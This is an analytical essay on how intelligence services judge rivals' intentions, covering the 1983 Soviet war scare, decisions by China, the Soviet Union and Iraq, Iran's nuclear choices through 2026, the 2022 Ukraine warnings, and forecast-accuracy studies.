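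The estimators listed three things they did not know well enough: what Soviet leaders were thinking, how Kremlin politics affected military operations, and how Moscow interpreted American exercises and reconnaissance. They had also not compared American and Soviet military activity in detail. The answer depended mainly on these facts, yet the estimators still declared themselves confident. They did allow that a real worry about attack was "conceivable". They also thought it quite possible that official propaganda had spread anxiety through the Soviet military and security services, which the board largely passed over in its criticism.

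In June William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Reagan a different assessment by his warning staff. It covered a longer period and drew attention to measures that were burdensome for Moscow. The Soviets had kept army trucks from helping with the harvest, converted tractor plants to make tanks, and delayed troop rotations. Casey argued that these burdens made the Soviet expressions of concern more credible, much as Grabo treated an expensive build-up as evidence of intent. Reagan called the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

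Some officials on the National Intelligence Council were upset that Casey had gone around an agreed estimate. In August the agencies issued a second SNIE, *Soviet Policy Toward the United States in 1984*, which repeated the May judgment in almost the same words. The agencies acknowledged that Soviet military activity had been extraordinary, but attributed it to long-standing plans. They were confident that they would detect preparations for war, though they conceded that their methods would give one to two months' warning at most.

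### The verdict of 1990

Perroots had become head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the letter he wrote when he retired prompted the board's review. The board's members read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They concluded that the two estimates had given the president an account that "understated the risks to the United States". They thought Soviet leaders had believed that an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, was becoming more likely.

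This contradicts the estimates less than it appears to, because the estimators were asking whether Soviet leaders expected a war soon. They agreed that those leaders were seriously worried about American military superiority later in the decade. A government can think a first strike is becoming more likely every year without expecting one soon. The direct conflict is over a few days in November 1983. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how worried they were.

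Its main complaint was about procedure. It wanted estimators to set out each plausible explanation in full and rate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if policymakers wrongly rejected it. In 1984 they could reasonably have rated propaganda the most likely explanation, but they should have added that treating a real fear as propaganda could help start a nuclear war, because American commanders might hold an exercise without realising it was provocative.

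The proposal seems right, although the board paid little attention to the harm the opposite mistake could do. If Moscow was faking its fear, delaying the Pershing missiles to calm the Soviets would have rewarded the bluff. But Washington had less risky precautions available that didn't require it to decide whether the fear was real. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, describes a CIA memorandum of March 1984 as a sign that some officials wanted to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that, without being soft on the Soviets, "we ought to tell them no one here has any intention" of attacking.

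McFarlane later recalled a less sympathetic Reagan, who thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid, which the United States could not let bother it, or faking fear, which deserved even less attention. If Reagan did reason this way, a better estimate might have changed very little.

### How real the scare was

The historian Simon Miles makes the best-known case against the board. In a 2019 talk, he said that the Eastern bloc's political, military and intelligence archives overturn the story of a near-war. He developed the argument in the article *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which finds that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" at the time of Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers of the exercise were calm about it. Mark Kramer, another Cold War historian, has called the episode a "non-crisis".

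Some of the board's evidence supports Miles on RYAN. The KGB had been sending out its questions since 1982, but according to the board, the new section of 50 officers who were to process the answers dates from the winter after the exercise. The KGB may therefore have been demanding warnings before it had a working system for judging them. The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the computer model, which the board says was running and producing monthly reports well before that winter.

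Gordievsky is also a weaker witness than he first seems. He knew a great deal about the KGB's instructions but nothing about the air alert, and he told his debriefers that RYAN might have been an internal political ploy. CIA officials who answered Perroots's letter in 1989 similarly suggested that the KGB might have exaggerated the threat to win the army's support for Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982. The Defense Intelligence Agency accepted that some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise attack possible, but attributed the Soviet measures mainly to instability in the leadership.

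East European files are good evidence of whether there was a panic across the alliance in November 1983. Moscow had enlisted its allies' intelligence services in RYAN, and Czechoslovak ministers heard in 1981 that the United States would attack sooner or later, so a panic should have left traces in Prague and East Berlin. The files are weaker evidence about the Soviet leadership. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, only a few members of the Politburo took part in its discussions of security, and an agreement of August 1981 allowed Moscow to send Warsaw Pact forces to war without consulting the allies. Andropov was gravely ill that autumn and died in February 1984. A fear confined to him and two or three colleagues could easily be missing from the allies' records.

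Some Soviet evidence points to real concern in the armed forces. In February 1984 a confidential General Staff journal published an article by a Colonel Levadov on NATO's exercises of the previous year. He wrote that they were difficult to tell from actual preparation for a large-scale attack. He was writing for fellow officers, so the article was not propaganda aimed at the West, but he may have been urging vigilance more than reporting what he feared.

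The air alert and the KGB's instructions are well documented, but nobody has produced a record showing that Andropov or the Politburo expected an attack that November, or explaining who decided on the air alert and why. The State Department's historians wrote that the reason for the Soviet response "remains unclear". The National Security Archive reported in November 2025 that the department had since deleted the appendix containing this judgment and Perroots's letter from its published history without giving notice. Copies of the appendix survive. It seems likely that some senior Soviet officers took the danger of a surprise attack seriously, but doubtful that the leadership came close to ordering a strike.

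### Why fear is harder to judge than aggression

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union ended the argument about Hitler's intentions. But when a government fears an attack that never comes, its fear fades and no event proves that it was afraid. American estimators were still divided about the war scare at the end of 1988. That year one group accepted, in a closely held annex, that high-level political concern had led to RYAN, while another repeated the old doubts in a more widely read estimate.

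The estimators also tended to treat propaganda and fear as rival explanations, although a government can have a real fear and exploit it at the same time. A Soviet leader who wanted to stop the Pershings would have said that they brought war closer whether or not he believed it. The fact that Moscow gained from the speeches was therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders did not mean them. Propaganda can also create real fear among the people who have to repeat it.

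To judge a rival's fear, analysts need to know what their own side has been doing. At the April meeting, the lone dissenter mentioned an unprecedented exercise in which three American aircraft carriers had headed towards Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. An analyst who did not know about such an exercise could not have explained the Soviet reaction to it. Many US officials told the board that they could not match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response. Commanders were largely free to exercise their forces as they chose, and the intelligence analysts' job was to watch the Soviet side.

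Secret orders are better evidence of fear than public speeches, since a government has less reason to fake alarm in documents its rival isn't meant to see. In 1985 American analysts strongly doubted that Moscow had meant its secret intelligence directives to leak. But Washington learned of the most informative directives late. Some reports within a secret system are also insincere, as the London station's were.

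## Whether an intention exists before leaders decide

Secret orders can show what a government has decided, but no order exists while its leaders are still making up their minds. Kent wrote that some uncertain statements in an estimate concern things that somebody knows but the analyst does not, such as the number of Bison bombers in service. Others concern things that nobody alive knows, sometimes because no one has decided them. His example was what Moscow's stance in Cuba would be in a year. Soviet leaders might have agreed to go without a plan for another six or eighteen months, or they might have a plan and drop it later. To illustrate, he suggested asking almost anyone about his plans for his 1965 holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again in a year.

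Later writers call these two groups secrets and mysteries. The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, said a hidden limit of intelligence is "its inability to transform a mystery into a secret" (quoted in Geopolitic.ro, 2024). It classed an enemy's intentions as secrets and a leader's true beliefs as a mystery. Gregory Treverton, an American intelligence scholar, prefers "puzzle" to "secret". In Smithsonian Magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, he explains that a mystery has no definitive answer because it depends on how a large number of factors will interact. An analyst can only identify the important factors and judge how they might combine.

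The Butler Review separates secrets from mysteries a little too neatly. An intention can be a secret only after someone has formed it, and what a leader believes today is a fact, however hard it is to discover.

### Three meanings of the word

People use "intention" for at least three different things:

- A settled plan: the leaders have chosen to act, and their orders exist somewhere. Hitler had such a plan for the Soviet Union from December 1940.
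- A disposition: the leaders have not chosen to act, but they would if certain conditions arose.
- An open decision: the leaders are still weighing the question, or have put it off, and could not say themselves what they will do.

Real cases can combine them. Japan's decision of 5 November 1941, for example, was a settled plan for war with a condition attached.

Once leaders have settled on a plan, a spy can steal it. Analysts can infer how a government is inclined to act from its past reactions, its private discussions and the contingencies it prepares for. When leaders haven't yet decided, analysts can learn who will make the decision, what those people disagree about and when they will have to choose, but not what they will choose. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba was already a secret that spies could have discovered when the agencies wrote their estimate, because the Presidium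 had approved it three months earlier.

### Why a perfect estimate can look wrong

Suppose a leader is undecided about attacking, and even someone who had read every paper in his office and knew his every thought would put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent. That is then the perfect estimate, but critics will fault the analysts who give it, either for thinking an attack unlikely if he attacks or for frightening the government for nothing if he does not.

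A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, takes the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for an attack, 0 for none) and squares it. Lower scores are better. For this leader, the scores are:

| Forecast chance of attack | Score if he attacks | Score if he does not | Average over many such leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
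| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

A perfect forecaster has the best average score, even though somebody else does better in any single case. If the true chance of an invasion is 40 per cent, an analyst who always says that nothing will happen beats the perfect forecaster six times out of ten. It would take roughly a hundred comparable cases to show clearly that the perfect forecaster's lead over a colleague who says 20 per cent was more than luck, and no intelligence service gets that many.

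According to GeekBoss, former CIA director Michael Hayden concluded from this that intelligence services cannot be accountable for mysteries in the same way as for secrets, because there was no answer in a safe for them to steal. He credited the point to his colleague John McLaughlin. It is a fair point, but also a convenient excuse, since a service can call almost any failure a mystery afterwards. Outsiders can still check some of a service's work on an open decision, including whether it wrote that the leaders had decided when they had not, and whether it named the conditions that later proved important.

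### Three decisions and their dates

Archives and memoirs now make it possible to compare the date of some decisions with the date of the action.

| Case | Visible preparations | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| China enters the Korean War | From July 1950 | 5 October, suspended on the 12th and confirmed on the 13th | 19 October |
| The Soviet Union invades Afghanistan | Small deployments from July 1979 | 12 December | 25 December |
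| Iraq invades Kuwait | From mid-July 1990 | Disputed, between early July and the end of the month | 2 August |

China began to assemble an army near the Korean border in July 1950, and in August Mao told his colleagues that it might have to fight. On 1 October, with the North Korean army collapsing, Stalin asked Mao for troops. Mao was inclined to agree, but many of his colleagues were not, and the next day he told the Soviet ambassador that China would hold back for the time being. A few hours later his premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. On 5 October the leadership decided to fight. A week later, after Stalin declined to provide immediate air support, it suspended the order to intervene and then confirmed it.

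A spy in Mao's office could therefore have misled Washington with accurate reports. On 2 or 12 October, he would have reported that China would not enter the Korean War. The CIA judged on 12 October that full-scale Chinese intervention in 1950 was possible but not probable. That was a defensible description of where the decision stood that day, but a poor forecast of the following week.

Soviet leaders took longer to reverse their decision. In March 1979, after a revolt in the Afghan city of Herat, Afghanistan's communist government asked Moscow for troops. The Politburo debated the request over three days and refused it, largely because an invasion would wreck relations with the West. But Gromyko had also told his colleagues that they could not afford to lose Afghanistan. The Politburo could hold both positions only while the Afghan government looked likely to survive. In September Hafizullah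 Amin overthrew President Nur Muhammad Taraki, whom Brezhnev had just received in Moscow, and later had Taraki killed. KGB officers suspected Amin of turning towards the United States. By December a handful of Soviet leaders had concluded that they would lose the country unless they invaded.

Saddam Hussein moved armoured divisions towards Kuwait in mid-July 1990. On 25 July he told the American ambassador that nothing would happen before his representatives had met the Kuwaitis. Several Arab leaders assured Washington that he was bluffing. Also on 25 July, Charles Allen, the senior American intelligence officer for warning, put the chance of war at about 60 per cent. The talks broke down on 1 August, and Iraqi troops crossed the border that night. It is still unclear whether Saddam had made a final decision when he met the ambassador, so nobody can say whether Allen's figure was a cautious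 estimate of a decision already made or a good estimate of one still open.

In the two cases with reliable dates, leaders decided about two weeks before they acted. An intelligence service that waited for proof of a decision would have had at most two weeks' warning, minus the time the news took to arrive. The preparations gave much longer notice, but they were also consistent with a government keeping its options open. American officials faced the same difficulty before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when they warned of an attack but were still unsure whether Putin had made his final decision.

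### What analysts can learn before a decision

Leaders have dispositions before they make decisions, and analysts can discover some of them. Analysts therefore need not limit themselves to counting weapons when a rival has not yet formed an intention. In early October 1950 the Chinese leaders had not decided to fight, but they had an army on the border, had long feared hostile forces in Korea, and had sent a threat through a neutral ambassador. An analyst could have written that China was likely to intervene if American troops approached its border, and that estimate would have been right even on the days when Mao had said no to intervening.

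American intelligence partly anticipated the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan before Soviet leaders had decided on it. On 14 September 1979, the director of central intelligence warned the White House that Soviet leaders might be about to commit their own forces to save the Afghan regime. They decided to do so three months later. The director had judged their situation correctly while they were still assessing it, though other American assessments that autumn still considered a large invasion unlikely.

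Contingency plans are harder to use as evidence of intention, because armed forces draw up plans for many wars that they never fight. A plan alone shows little more than that officers have considered an attack. Rehearsals and spending on a particular plan are more informative, as are the costly build-ups that Grabo described.

Even a good estimate of a leader's disposition can stop being relevant if the leader loses power. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) quotes a 1974 American estimate of whether Iran would seek nuclear weapons. If the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had gone ahead with weapons, the agencies had "no doubt" that Iran would follow. This was a careful forecast because it specified the leader and the conditions. But a revolution removed the shah in 1979 and he died the next year, so the forecast was never tested.

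### Iran without a known decision, 2003 to 2025

The Islamic Republic that replaced him spent decades acquiring the means to build a bomb, but outsiders could not confirm any decision to build one. In a 2015 interview quoted in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* (Zimmt, 2026), former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that Iran had wanted an option for the day when its enemies might threaten it with nuclear weapons, but that it never had a plan to use that option. He was describing a disposition, and he had an obvious motive to deny a settled plan. American agencies believe that Iranian military organisations were working to develop nuclear weapons until 2003.

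In 2005 those agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), they instead judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by the middle of 2007. They added that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons".

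The estimators also tried to work out Iran's disposition. They thought it had stopped mainly because of international pressure after its secret nuclear work was exposed, and inferred that its leaders weighed advantages and disadvantages rather than rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences. But they admitted they could not tell whether Tehran had set deadlines or criteria for starting again. They added that any decision by Iran to give up the aim of a bomb would be "inherently reversible".

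According to Treverton, a June 2007 draft essentially repeated the 2005 judgment, but the analysts reviewed their work after new information arrived. The published version caused an uproar in Washington because its opening sentence seemed to remove the case for sanctions as well as for war. President Bush called the language "eye-popping". A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert work on uranium, excluding the declared enrichment plants, which worried the administration most. Treverton thinks policymakers wanted to know how much to worry about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and that the estimators answered a narrower question.

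Critics also attacked the estimate for relying on intentions. JCPA (2007), writing in Israel two days after the estimate's release, called intentions the most unreliable part of intelligence and said that judgments about them often reflect the assessor's biases. This criticism does not apply to the controversial finding that a secret programme had stopped, because that is a claim about past activity. Treverton reports that later information tended to confirm the finding. The estimators had mostly said they did not know what Iran's leaders wanted next.

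American officials repeated the judgment for years. In January 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building weapons and that he did not know if it would eventually decide to do so. The annual threat assessment of March 2025 (quoted in The Intercept, 2025) still found that Iran was not building a weapon and that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme. It added that pressure on him to do so had probably grown.

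The wording had barely changed since 2007, but it had become much less reassuring, because a statement that a rival has not decided gives only about as much warning as the time the rival would need after deciding. In 2007 the agencies expected that Iran would need until between 2010 and 2015 to make enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. In June 2025 the American commander for the Middle East told Congress that Iran could make that much in a week and enough for ten weapons in three weeks, CBS News reported.

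How long Iran would have needed to build a usable weapon was also in dispute. Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, puts it at a few months. News-Press NOW's *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (2025) reported that American intelligence agencies thought it was years. The estimates differ partly because a stock of uranium, a crude device and a missile warhead are different things, each harder to make than the one before.

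### How the United States and Israel read the same evidence

The American and Israeli governments shared their intelligence on Iran closely but still disagreed about it before Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, they disagreed partly over how much it mattered that Khamenei had not authorised a weapon if Iran could finish one quickly once he did. Israeli officials also concluded that Iran meant to rush to build a bomb now that its allied militias in the region were falling apart. Trump sided with them against his own director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, telling reporters, "I don't care what she said" (Michigan Public, 2025).

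Much of this disagreement was about which meaning of intention to use. American analysts were reporting on whether Iran had a settled plan, and they had found none. The Israelis were forecasting what Iran would do as its position worsened, which is a judgment about its disposition. Both could have been right, but an Israeli claim that Iran had already begun to sprint would have needed evidence of a decision, and Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that neither government presented any.

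John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told senators that the absence of an order was of limited use as a guide. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field and obviously meant to score. The comparison describes Iran's capability well but misleads about its motive, because a football team gains nothing by stopping one yard short, whereas Iran believed that it did. According to Zimmt, Khamenei thought that being close to a weapon would deter Iran's enemies without the drawbacks of having one, and he held back from the last step probably because he feared a war with Israel and the United States. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, by Levite and Dalton, cites a 2024 interview in which Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described the result by saying that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine of the car, and that each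 served its own purpose.

Khamenei's strategy failed to prevent the attack it was meant to deter. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) explains that the risk of a quick Iranian bomb might have deterred Iran's adversaries, but it also gave them a reason to strike first.

### The position in December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. According to ArcaMax, American officials said in March that they knew little about whether the new leader wanted a bomb.

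By July their agencies believed that Mojtaba Khamenei wanted a nuclear weapon more than his father had, according to a New York Times report summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. The agencies had seen no move to restart enrichment or weapons work, though Iran had taken centrifuges into a fortified complex under Pickaxe Mountain. Much of the information about Khamenei's views dated from before the war. He had been in hiding since the strike that killed his father, and had limited contact even with other Iranian officials.

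That is useful evidence of his disposition, but it may be out of date. As the leader's son, he could favour a bomb in private without having to answer for the decision. He now has to weigh the chance that foreign intelligence would detect an attempt to build one and that a third attack would follow.

Iranians are arguing in public about whether to build a bomb. Zimmt found in August that the camp in favour had grown, but that the debate did not yet appear settled. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament had called for nuclear weapons. Others replied that nuclear-armed states get attacked too, or that control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil reaches the world, had proved a better deterrent. Zimmt allows that some of these doubters may be covering for a secret programme, but he thinks at least some are sincere. If he is right, the most accurate statement available about Iran's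 intention is that its leaders have not made up their minds.

Meanwhile outsiders know less about Iran's capability than they did before the first attack. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025. They cannot verify the whereabouts of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency's director has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs, and they do not know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president is threatening to attack it. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of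 the agency's board on 19 November. In early 2025 analysts had to guess at the wishes of Iran's leaders but could measure its stockpile, and now they have to guess at the stockpile too.

### When the forecaster's government affects the decision

In June 2025, before the United States joined the war, senior American intelligence officials said that Iran had not decided to build a nuclear bomb but could race for one if the United States struck its underground enrichment plant at Fordow or if someone killed the supreme leader. Iran International reported their comments, citing the New York Times. American bombers hit Fordow within days, and the supreme leader died eight months later.

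The forecast is hard to score. No race was visible by July 2026, but the strikes had destroyed much of what Iran would have used in one, and the word "could" makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War* reported in June that Western officials nevertheless saw a greater risk of a covert Iranian weapon than before the first attack. The bombing probably gave Iran's leaders both a stronger motive to build a weapon and a stronger reason for caution, and it is difficult to tell from outside which will matter more.

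Threats can also deter a state from building a weapon. In *The Iranian Nuclear Strategy*, Shine and Zimmt (2024) argued that Iran could well change its policy and that a credible military threat was needed to dissuade it. If Iran never builds a bomb, supporters of that advice will say that the threat worked, and others will say that Iran never meant to build one.

A single probability is a poor guide when a rival's decision depends on one's own. Suppose the chance that Iran tries to build a bomb is 10 per cent if nobody attacks it and 30 per cent if somebody does, and an analyst thinks an attack is as likely as not. The analyst's overall estimate would be 20 per cent. A president deciding whether to attack would learn almost nothing from that figure, because he needs the two separate ones. The CIA's judgment of 12 October 1950 had the same weakness. It gave a single forecast of what China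 would do for the rest of the year, when the American government still had to choose how close to the Chinese border its army should go. Zhou had at least told Washington which of its own decisions to consider, though historians disagree about whether a halt at the 38th parallel would have kept China out.

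## How often intentions are judged correctly

Barbarossa, Pearl Harbor and Cuba are famous partly because somebody misjudged a rival, so they cannot show how often intelligence services judge intentions correctly. Historians seldom write about years when analysts correctly expected a neighbour to stay at peace. The few attempts to measure accuracy suggest that experienced analysts do well on ordinary questions about foreign governments, while officials who answer quickly are much too confident. Both results are hard to apply to decisions to go to war because such decisions are rare.

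### Why nobody has a batting average

Abbot Smith, who helped to write US national estimates, once tried to calculate their success rate. *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969) puts the number issued since 1950 at about 1,200 to 1,500, containing at least 25,000 judgments. Smith gave up because most of the judgments were so easy that a high score would have meant little, and he could not check some of the others. If an estimate forecast Moscow's response to a policy that Washington never adopted, nobody could know whether the forecast was right.

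How accurate an intelligence service appears depends heavily on the measure used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a service makes 1,000 judgments over ten years about whether a given state will attack another in the next six months. Ten attacks happen. The service predicts six of them, raises 20 false alarms and misses four attacks, which the public would mostly remember. It is right 97.6 per cent of the time, it catches 60 per cent of the attacks, and 23 per cent of its warnings come true. A service that never warned of an attack would be right 99 per cent of the time.

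Some of the 20 false alarms might also have been warnings that somebody acted on. Abbot Smith could not say how to score an estimate that led the United States to prevent the event it forecast.

Hindsight distorts even the judgments that people can check. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the September 1962 estimate on Cuba had ruled out a Soviet missile base "without reservation". Abbot Smith replied that the text was laboured and full of doubt, though he admitted it left an unmistakable impression that the Soviets would not build such a base. Reviewing old cases more carefully may not fix this. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, point to other complex fields in which experts who reviewed their own work often drew lessons that measurement showed to be wrong. They wanted intelligence agencies to score their forecasts, but *Tracking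 accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most still do not.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The American and British warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 are the clearest recent success. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) describes the intelligence behind them. US officials said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and learned its plans in "extraordinary detail". Britain's signals intelligence agency and its foreign intelligence service, MI6, also contributed. Satellite photographs showed the troops gathering, and British officials noticed that important units sent to Belarus for a 2021 exercise had stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. Later the Russians moved medical supplies, including blood, towards the border.

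Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that they doubted the United States could read Putin's communications. They thought U.S. agencies had more likely intercepted those of people further down the chain of command, who had to learn of the plan as the orders spread. A plan to invade with more than 100,000 troops is difficult to confine to a handful of advisers.

American officials described the state of Putin's decision differently over the months:

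| Date | American judgment |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | A "significant strategic attack" is likely, and the Russians believe they can take Kyiv in 72 hours |
| November | CIA director William Burns and the ambassador to Russia, back from talks in Moscow, tell Biden that Moscow has made up its mind |
| December | Russia could assemble up to 175,000 troops for an offensive in early 2022, but Putin has not yet decided |
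| January 2022 | The prevailing view is still that he has not decided |
| Less than a week before the invasion | Biden says he is "convinced" that Russia will attack within days |

The November entry comes from Massicot (2023) and the others from Gustafson and colleagues. The entries are hard to reconcile if "decided" means the same thing in each. Burns had based his conclusion on a meeting with Nikolai Patrushev, an adviser to Putin who said nothing about an invasion but seemed confident that the Russian army could do what it liked. Burns may have been judging what Putin was likely to decide, while the December statement meant that nobody had found a final order.

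Gustafson and colleagues think the agencies were right that Putin would decide only at the last minute. Their evidence is that the invasion surprised even some members of the Russian government and armed forces. Their surprise shows that few people knew, but Putin could have decided months earlier and told almost nobody.

American officials shared specifics with Ukrainian and European leaders before being certain that Russia had decided to invade. They were doing so by early November, when Russia had 90,000 troops near the border, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). They were less successful at predicting the date, and at various times expected an attack on 20 January, on 16 February, and before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February.

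### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv disagreed

French military intelligence had a clear picture of the build-up. Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said afterwards that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack. Intelligence from NATO allies changed their minds the evening before the invasion, which suggests France had not seen all the intelligence available to the United States.

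The French were right that the war would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But Putin's choice depended on the losses he expected, and the Americans had evidence from October 2021 that the Russians expected to be in Kyiv within three days. Gustafson and colleagues call the French error mirror imaging. More precisely, the French analysts estimated Russia's losses and assumed that Putin had reached a similar estimate.

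The German position was closer to the American one than it looked. In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was ready to attack but that the decision had "not yet been made". American officials were saying much the same, but they treated an open decision as a reason to prepare for war, while Kahl stressed the many other things Russia might do. Shortly before the invasion, he reportedly told Burns that it was not going to happen.

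Ukrainian officials made a more specific mistake. They expected the main attack to come in the east, in the Donbas, where fighting had gone on since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, partly because they considered the ground there unsuitable for an offensive. At the start of the invasion, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1.

It is harder to tell what President Volodymyr Zelensky believed, because he had reasons to sound sceptical in public whatever he thought. In late January he called the build-up psychological pressure, but he also said that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, and he feared that chaos would drive people to flee before the Russians came. His commander-in-chief had pressed for faster mobilisation and met political resistance.

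### What the warners got wrong about the fighting

American intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall within a week or two, according to The Intercept (2022). The administration secretly withdrew some of its intelligence personnel, and the CIA began planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory. US officials had forecast 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian military deaths and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian ones. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and called this "a bad assessment".

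Many outside experts made the same mistake. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes their judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality" and finds their certainty as remarkable as the error. Analysts had counted Russian tanks and aircraft well enough, but they were much worse at judging morale, training and command, which are hard to observe before a war. Some may also have been overcorrecting for their error months earlier, when they expected Afghanistan's army to hold out and it collapsed.

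Some critics argue that Western governments would have sent more weapons sooner if they had expected Ukraine to survive. The same error may also have made the correct warning of an invasion easier to believe. American officials who, like Putin, expected Kyiv to fall in days could readily imagine him trying to take it, while a French analyst who foresaw a ruinous war could not. The Americans' access to Russian plans probably contributed far more to their correct judgment.

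### A scorecard from Canada

The best evidence on routine forecasts comes from a Canadian government unit that recorded its probabilities as numbers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines reports that 15 of its analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions, each clear forecast had a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10. Subject experts from outside the unit then established what had happened.

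Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgments. They removed explanations of past events, conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), forecasts too vague to be given a numerical probability, forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, and a few other judgments, which left 1,514. In 94 per cent of those, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50 per cent.

The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.24. The score stayed low when Mandel and Barnes included the cases they had excluded. It was 0.090 with the ambiguous outcomes and 0.097 when they treated the vague forecasts as 50% predictions.

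The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had raised 75 per cent to 90 per cent, and 90 per cent to certainty. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts who must defend every judgment to sceptical managers and readers learn to be cautious.

Easy questions could also produce good scores, as Abbot Smith had warned. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". They again found that analysts were highly skilled but underconfident, and the forecasts highlighted as key judgments were as good as the rest. That is reassuring, although the analysts had still chosen what to forecast.

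### Overconfidence among 1,894 officials

Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found almost the opposite. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were attending four defence colleges and schools. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

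When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true about 57 per cent of the time. When they said 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too certain. With less extreme answers, 96 per cent of them would have scored better.

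The officials also tended to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110 per cent, though they should total no more than 100. An official who asks only "Is this country preparing to attack?" may therefore get a higher estimate of the chance of attack than one who asks the analyst to divide 100 per cent among several explanations.

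The two studies measured different things. The Canadian analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, and they had time to think and managers to satisfy. Friedman's officials answered quickly on many subjects, mostly about present facts, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. The officials also made a smaller number of real forecasts, which were even more overconfident, though those questions may have been harder. Other research on intelligence products has found mixed results. Friedman cites one study of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others, and another of US estimates on nuclear proliferation, which were poor at first but improved.

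### How far the scores apply to decisions for war

One of the published Canadian forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. An analyst could repeat that forecast for decades, including just before one of the countries attacked a neighbour by surprise, and still be on the correct side of 50 per cent nearly every time. Mandel and Barnes did not report separately how often their analysts foresaw wars.

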